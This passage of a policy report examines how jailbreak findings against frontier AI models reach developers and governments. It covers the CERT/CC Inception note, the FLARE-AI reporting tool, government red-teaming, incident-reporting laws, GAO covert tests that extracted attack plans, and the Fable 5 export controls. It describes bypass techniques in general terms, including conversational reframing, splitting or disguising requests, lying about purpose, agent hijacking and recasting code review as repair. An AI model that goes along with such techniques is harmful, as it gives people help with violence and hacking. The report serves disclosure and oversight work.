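Knowing people at a developer helps a finder get attention for a jailbreak, but doesn't ensure that the developer will fix the problem. Although Gleave has personal contacts at several developers, he and Barton-Cooper describe FAR.AI's experience as uneven. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Both Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which most researchers can't do.

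Developers have reasons to dispute a jailbreak's severity. A finder knows that a safeguard failed, but may not know whether the answer was accurate or gave any uplift. OpenAI's exclusion of material that a search engine would find is therefore reasonable. Developers also have reasons not to rush a fix. The new Fable 5 classifier, for example, blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The developer is judging its own product, often by a private rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these rubrics differ between companies, so a finding that one developer treats as top severity might be considered minor by another. Outsiders can't tell whether a disagreement is honest or self-serving without seeing the rubric and the evidence.

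Concern about legal liability may also discourage developers from replying to finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help people who sue it for negligence. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak report creates such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, as a sign that companies worry about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its support. None of this shows that any company has ignored a report for legal reasons, and an understaffed safety team would explain SpaceXAI's silence just as well.

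Strict confidentiality may deter some finders from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work was in their field but that the NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how skilled red-teamers behave. But people who opt out have few other places to report a jailbreak, and many jailbreakers post their findings on X.

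### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

Reporting gets harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In spring 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which normally coordinates fixes for software flaws, handled two such jailbreaks together. David Kuszmar reported one, known as Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Both get past refusals by reframing the conversation, and each worked across companies' models with almost the same wording.

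On 25 April the centre published the two jailbreaks as note VU#667211. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March and X (for Grok) only on 8 April, 17 days before publication. The note doesn't list Microsoft, which makes Copilot, among the notified companies, so readers can't tell whether anyone warned Microsoft.

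Only DeepSeek's answer appears in the note. The company thanked the reporter and described the finding as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture. It said that the internal settings the model had seemed to reveal were hallucinations, and that it would keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the same note names DeepSeek among the affected services. Probably DeepSeek was denying that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, and the form had no better option for that answer.

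CERT/CC wrote that it had received no statement from any of the other six companies. Yet under "Solution" in the same note, it wrote that various vendors, which it didn't name, had provided statements and had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks.

The machine-readable version of the note is even more misleading. Security teams use software to read such files and find out which products need attention. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in this format, affected and not affected. DeepSeek is the only company with either status, and it is listed as not affected. A program that relied on the status fields would report that the jailbreaks affected nobody.

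CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk. It warned that attackers could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware. The note contains no severity score or baseline comparison, so it is hard to say how much help an attacker would have gained.

CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April 2025, without stating which companies had changed their services or whether the changes worked. At least one finder thinks Anthropic's did not work. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, says that a researcher who had worked with CERT staff reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". The researcher says that Inception still worked on Claude, with the same prompts, a few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, and that the company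 did not answer further reports. This is one person's account of their own test. If it is right, either the original fix was inadequate or a later version of Claude lost the protection. A developer can guard against the second possibility by retesting old jailbreaks on every new model.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Some of the problems with VU#667211 were clerical. A company was missing from a list, and a form lacked the right categories. Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to address such problems. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and shared infrastructure for passing on reports.

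The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security bodies and AI incident databases, and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longer forms discourage finders, but short ones often omit what developers need. To act on a report about Claude, for instance, a developer wants to know the exact version, whether the finder used the website, the API or another company's product, and where the finder was, since laws differ. Instead of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

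FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Someone reporting a new jailbreak would typically answer no, yes and no. The tool then shows only the questions relevant to that kind of report. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the tool stops the submission and explains which authorities to contact.

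Next the finder describes the flaw and the system it affects. Only six fields are required, but the finder can fill in up to 30. The tool uses the earlier answers to show which company policies the behaviour may violate and to suggest who should receive the report.

FLARE-AI then generates a file with a standard label for each piece of information, so that a recipient's software can sort the report automatically. The finder can download the file and send it privately, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The finder can instead choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the tool sends the report to each one chosen. When a report names a particular model, the tool adds that model's developer and the relevant coordinators to the list.

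Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers also used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. They came across ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option, which the team corrected. The sessions are decent evidence that people can use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, which matter much more.

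A tool like this might have prevented CERT/CC's gap over Microsoft in March 2025, because it would have prompted a finder who named Copilot to include Microsoft, its maker. It would also help finders who don't know whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues met several researchers who had found flaws affecting more than one developer, and many didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers seem to forward few such reports to each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public figures on how much they use the agreement.

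Sending a report of a dangerous jailbreak to more recipients increases the risk that a working prompt could leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might target collections of unfixed flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. They also accept that the tool doesn't settle whether finders are legally safe. Only developers can offer a safe harbour against their own lawsuits and bans, and only they can decide whether to answer a report. When CERT/CC contacted seven companies about the Inception jailbreak in 2025, it had one statement from them to publish.

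## By what routes do findings reach officials?

CERT/CC collects reports so that companies will fix the flaws. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model need to know how dangerous a jailbreak is, and how well they can judge that depends on what they receive. Some get the model itself and can attack it. Others read a report, watch a demonstration, or hear a description from someone who may have a stake in the outcome.

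### Standing test agreements

CAISI and UK AISI find many jailbreaks themselves. Under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, they attack models and safeguards, often before release, and report the weaknesses to the developer. UK AISI says it does this work to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure.

In September 2025, both companies published accounts of what the institutes had found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the clearest numbers. That July, CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on the user's behalf, and found two new software flaws. At first, CAISI's team thought the product's other protections would keep attackers from using the flaws. Then the team combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and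 the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

That is very fast, but it is weak evidence of how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. CAISI's attack relied on ordinary software flaws as well as on misleading the model, so engineers could stop it by patching the software alone.

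UK AISI's work for OpenAI was closer to ordinary jailbreaking. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. UK AISI also found product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of the repairs took. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers attacked again after each round of repairs.

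UK AISI's testers had help that a criminal would not have. They could use unreleased safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and read OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts. An outsider would probably have found fewer weaknesses in the same time.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Bans are less effective against an attacker who can keep opening new accounts.

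Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the kinds of flaws in more detail, but gives neither a total count nor repair times. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some attacks gave the classifiers false information about a conversation, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. Others disguised harmful requests or broke them into pieces that looked innocent. One universal jailbreak revealed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still working on improvements based on that result when it published.

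Anthropic could patch some flaws, but at least one required a redesign. This makes it hard to set a single repair deadline for all jailbreaks. It also shows that a government tester can get a developer to undertake a redesign, which takes longer than a patch.

Both accounts come from the companies. UK AISI and NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, each published a short statement that referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The public therefore knows roughly what the institutes told the developers, but very little about what they told their own governments.

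The agreements are still voluntary. The institutes continued to test newer models in 2026, including Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, since no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access.

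This route gives officials the best evidence. They can repeat an attack, vary it, and run the model without safeguards to see what it could have done. But the testing depends on the developer's cooperation, and a mistake by the developer can spoil it. OpenAI's configuration problem, for example, kept UK AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The evidence also goes to specialists, so a cabinet secretary or White House adviser still depends on the specialists' summary, and may not ask for one.

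### Notice from the developer

A developer that learns of a jailbreak from an outside finder can report it to the government. On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic publicly committed to doing so. It said that when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also share any new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have them tested independently.

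In the same announcement, Anthropic promised government partners early copies of its threat intelligence reports, which describe attempts to misuse its models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions a case from the September edition, in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

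These commitments go further than Anthropic's earlier public policies, but they leave a lot to its judgement, because Anthropic set no deadline, named no agency and didn't define "significant". It placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to that day in its minor category. Read literally, then, the commitment might not have required Anthropic to notify anyone about Amazon's finding, although the government considered that finding serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic would probably report a similar finding now, having seen what can happen when officials hear about one from someone else.

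It is also unclear how much officials would receive. A developer has the best records of a jailbreak and the strongest interest in how officials interpret them. CAISI can test new safeguards itself, but to check that they stop a particular jailbreak it would need that jailbreak, and the commitment doesn't mention handing over prompts.

Anthropic wants binding rules on these matters that apply equally to all frontier developers. Some laws already require developers to report incidents, but they were not written with jailbreaks in mind.

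### What the law requires

Developers have no clear legal duty in California, New York or the European Union to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

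- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

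Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it is about models that deceive their developers, whereas a typical jailbreak involves a user deceiving the model. The second category could cover a jailbreak, but only if the harm came from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report a jailbreak that had helped someone kill several people.

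When a developer has to report, California's officials receive a short written statement with the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The law doesn't require the developer to include prompts or give access to the model. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but those incidents must meet the same definition.

SB 53 might still cover jailbreaks indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a breach. A developer that promised in its framework to notify officials of serious jailbreaks would have a legal duty to do so, which a promise in a company announcement would not automatically create.

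New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered a broader range of incidents than California's law. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a "safety incident" included the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would arguably have met that test even if nobody had been hurt. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes gave developers 72 hours to report, so New York's officials should hear about much the same events as California's, but sooner.

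The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A jailbreak can count as a serious incident only if it leads, even indirectly, to a single death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent harms.

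However, the Code gives the AI Office another way to learn of it. Signatories submit a report on each model's risks and must update it if they have good reason to think that events, including near misses, have materially undermined its conclusions. If a developer had cited strong safeguards to justify releasing a model, the discovery of a universal jailbreak would probably require an update. The AI Office would then receive a revised risk assessment, which might contain little about the jailbreak itself. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance in another way.

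Amazon's finding would not have met the incident definition in any of these laws, since nobody has reported any harm from it.

Under the current definitions, officials may hear about a dangerous jailbreak only after someone has used it, too late to prevent the first attack. There is a reasonable case for limiting the duty to incidents that cause harm, because a state emergency office could do little with a stream of minor bypasses. A duty that covered only broad jailbreaks that the developer had reproduced would produce far fewer reports than one that covered every bypass, and it would still give officials some warning.

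### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls on Fable 5, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It provides for a clearing house, where government and industry can pool reports of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and agree on which to fix first. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by a law firm, its members are:

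- the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security
- the National Cyber Director
- the directors of the National Security Agency and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks

They are supposed to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm any that are found, and arrange for patches to reach the people who need them.

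The administration launched the clearing house, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent.

Commentators differ on what the Gold Eagle clearinghouse accepts. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes it as a place to share "AI cyber threat information", which could easily include jailbreaks. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it more narrowly, as a new option for companies that want to share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI models.

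The narrower description fits the official wording much better. All the functions that Steptoe lists concern software vulnerabilities and patches. At the launch, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of coordinating AI-discovered vulnerabilities and their patches. The White House announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks or flaws in AI models. On the public evidence, Gold Eagle takes reports of software flaws, including those that AI finds, and has no stated role in handling jailbreaks.

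In June, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearing house under the heading "Rapid information sharing on safeguards", next to its promise to notify officials of jailbreaks, so it may hope to send jailbreaks there too. But its models find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, which is enough to explain why it would join.

Amazon's finding could fall awkwardly on both sides of the boundary. Any new software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified would belong in Gold Eagle, but the method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards would not. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would divide similarly, because the two software flaws look like ordinary vulnerabilities and the hijacking does not.

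Gold Eagle's rules were unclear at the start, even for software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's note of 29 July, points out that the administration had not yet explained how companies could take part, what confidentiality they could expect, or how officials would set priorities. If the government ever opened Gold Eagle to jailbreaks, finders would need to know how confidential their reports would be, because a working prompt can stay dangerous until the developer has a complete fix.

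### The GAO's covert tests

Officials can also attack the public product themselves, without going through the developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally reviews how federal agencies perform, did this in spring 2026 after Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked it to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) dates the whole audit from December 2025 to October 2026.

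GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the design of the tests. After discussions with experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO labels the platforms A to D in the results and doesn't reveal which is which. The companies did not know about the tests while they were under way.

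According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised in response to each platform's answers. They planned to stop once they had potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

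GAO obtained a plan from every platform in less than 12 hours:

| Platform | Attack | Location suggested | Timing suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicle bomb | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Vehicle bomb | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | Season of the year |

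In every test, the safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Either measure would have come too late to stop a real attacker, who would already have seen the plan.

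GAO did more than most jailbreak testers to check the quality of the answers. It consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and sent investigators to look at suggested locations and find out whether suggested materials were available. The investigators did not build anything, and GAO did not try to verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if a person would probably be able to carry it out with the information provided, according to Brinsa, but this judgement does not show that an attack would succeed.

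The tests are less informative about uplift. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the danger is speed, because the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's summary of its methods mentions no comparison group that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so the time saved is a plausible estimate that GAO did not test.

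ABC News reports that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, so the results provide little evidence about any one platform. But all four tests succeeded, which would happen only about 6% of the time if each had an independent 50% chance of success. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that determined people could usually get a plan out of leading platforms that spring. They can't show which company had the best safeguards, because GAO gave the platforms different tasks and withheld their names.

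GAO's and FAR.AI's results don't necessarily conflict, because their tests differed. GAO got plans out of both Claude and ChatGPT with common techniques, but its investigators could adapt as they went and needed only one plan per platform. FAR.AI tested newer models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a fixed set of mostly public attacks. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on most requests in an area, and found none.

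### How the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their written comments. Each company said it had improved its safeguards since the spring. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected to comparing the models and wrote that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail. In its letter, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic also admitted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

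OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and, according to Brinsa, concluded that only three fell short of its current policies. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, described a similar conversation with one of the companies. Its staff had sorted the answers to more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh told FedScoop that the investigators had still obtained the "nefarious information" they were after.

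OpenAI and GAO may both be right, because OpenAI graded individual answers, while GAO judged what a person had at the end of the conversation. Someone who collects a plan in small pieces may need very few answers that break the rules, or none. GAO's measure is the better guide to danger, though OpenAI's is more useful for finding which answers its safeguards should have blocked.

SpaceXAI replied that the Grok answers came from paid American accounts, and Brinsa reports that it has separate moderation policies for those accounts. That may explain the result, but it isn't very reassuring, since an attacker can buy a subscription too.

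### What officials received from GAO

GAO dated its report 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November. It withheld the prompts and the details of the plans for safety reasons, so readers in Congress can't reproduce the finding and must trust GAO's account. The companies were in a better position, because GAO shared its findings with those that asked.

Retelling can also introduce mistakes. FedScoop, for example, reported that two platforms had suggested drone attacks, but GAO's results list one drone attack and one attack with firearms. Anyone can correct this small error by checking the published report, but officials who hear about a jailbreak in a meeting have no such document.

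The table of contents of GAO's report lists concluding observations and the companies' views, but no recommendations section. GAO concludes that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk to the country, and it expects companies to keep refining their safeguards. The political response has come from Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. Mascaro reports that one of the senator's first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety.

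### Demonstrations and informal contact

A demonstration can persuade an official who wouldn't read a 61-page audit. House members have seen a Homeland Security demonstration of what AI models can be made to do. Someone watching a model give a dangerous answer learns that its safeguards can fail, but usually can't tell how many attempts failed beforehand or whether the answer is correct. Officials also need to know which model was used, because a demonstration on an open-weight model with its safeguards removed shows nothing about the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT. A demonstration is therefore much more useful if officials can keep the prompts and have CAISI run them again.

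Informal contact is even faster. An executive who knows a cabinet secretary or a White House adviser can raise a concern the same day, without forms, definitions or deadlines, as in the June 2026 call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the administration. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but the executive has seldom run the tests personally, and the official has only a description to rely on.

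Regular contact between a developer and the government doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic says it had been working closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies for several weeks before the export controls were imposed. It reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government in the two weeks or so afterward.

| Route | What officials receive | Can they repeat the result? | Main weakness |
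|---|---|---|---|
| Test agreements | The model and its safeguards, often before release | Yes | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
| Notice from the developer | A notification, and in Anthropic's case new safeguards to test | Only if the developer shares the prompts | The developer decides what is significant |
| Legal duties | A short incident report, or in the EU possibly a revised risk assessment | Not from the report alone | Incident definitions mostly require harm |
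| Gold Eagle | Reports of software flaws | Yes, for software flaws | No stated role for jailbreaks |
| GAO's covert tests | A written report without prompts or model names | GAO's investigators could try, but its readers can't | One test per platform |
| Demonstration | A live example | Only if they get the prompts and the model | Hides failed attempts |
| Informal contact | A description | No | Officials must trust the speaker |

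## What happened when Amazon's finding reached the White House?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release, to comply with a government order. Much of what the public knows about those days comes from unnamed officials and from people close to Anthropic or Amazon, who had reasons to defend their own side's conduct.

### Earlier quarrels

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been quarrelling for months. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks meant that Anthropic was spreading alarm about AI to get regulation that would suit its business.

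Early in 2026, the two sides fell out over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label, which no US business had received before, barred defence contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued and won in August. District Judge Rita Lin wrote that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

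Anthropic and the government also quarrelled over who could use Mythos, the line of models that includes Fable 5. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, and in spring 2026 it consulted the government about which organisations should get it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

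Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off the telecommunications firm without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

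Sacks and a White House official denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order. The August ruling makes retaliation easier to believe, but it concerned the Pentagon's conduct and isn't evidence of the Commerce Department's motives. The dispute over access to Mythos probably mattered more. If the Post is right, some officials distrusted Anthropic and wanted export controls before Amazon's researchers found anything.

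### Amazon's tests and Jassy's calls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had also made clear it would treat Fable 5 as the first test of the president's 2 June executive order.

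Amazon's researchers tested the model that week. They found that it refused to review code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as repairing the code. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that had been scheduled some time earlier to discuss something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding, and that the officials suggested raising it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted cyberattacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said that the hacking abilities of all leading models were a concern, including those from other companies.

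It is unclear whether Amazon did the tests on its own initiative. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Its spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details.

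Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, but it had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Trying to damage Anthropic would therefore have put Amazon's own money at risk. Herrera and Nolan found no clear evidence of whether Jassy expected the conversation to lead to export controls, though they think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

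Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reports that five other companies had also found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither outlet names the companies, and a company can call to express concern without having jailbroken anything. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

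### Friday 12 June

Officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings, and felt afterwards that they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), by the Politico reporters Sophia Cai and Cheyenne Haslett. Politico's account does not say whether the NSA repeated the tests or only read about them.

The administration says it spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government first called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior official complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable. A source close to the company denied this, saying its executives were in touch with the White House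 within 15 minutes.

Amodei then had three calls with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Amodei argued that the bypass was limited to one method and was not a serious threat. According to Politico's sources in the administration, he asked for more time and information but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent replied that this was a "bad decision".

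Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

The order was a letter from Lutnick to Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

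US export controls usually work through published rules that apply to every exporter. Lutnick instead used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect without public notice and does not affect other companies with similar products.

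The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If Fable 5 counted as controlled technology and using it counted as a release, Anthropic would need a licence to serve a French engineer working in Ohio, just as it would to serve one in Paris. It would also need a licence to let its own foreign employees use the model.

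Anthropic could not sort its users this way. It already blocked users in China, but it had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The problem was worse for people who used the model through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that a business might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool or an automated agent that foreign employees used. Anthropic might see only an American company's account. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers, while older ones such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

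The government could have foreseen this. An order that covered only users in named countries would have been much easier to follow, particularly since Anthropic was already blocking China. It is unclear whether officials wanted a complete shutdown or chose the quickest legal tool, but they had been asking Anthropic all day to take the models down, and the letter achieved that.

### Doubts about the legal basis

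The letter cited a regulation on "military-intelligence end use", meaning use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited the risk that these services could deploy the models. But the order applied to citizens of every country, including close allies, and Harvard Law Review notes that it did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models. Anthropic also said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

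The letter's other authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

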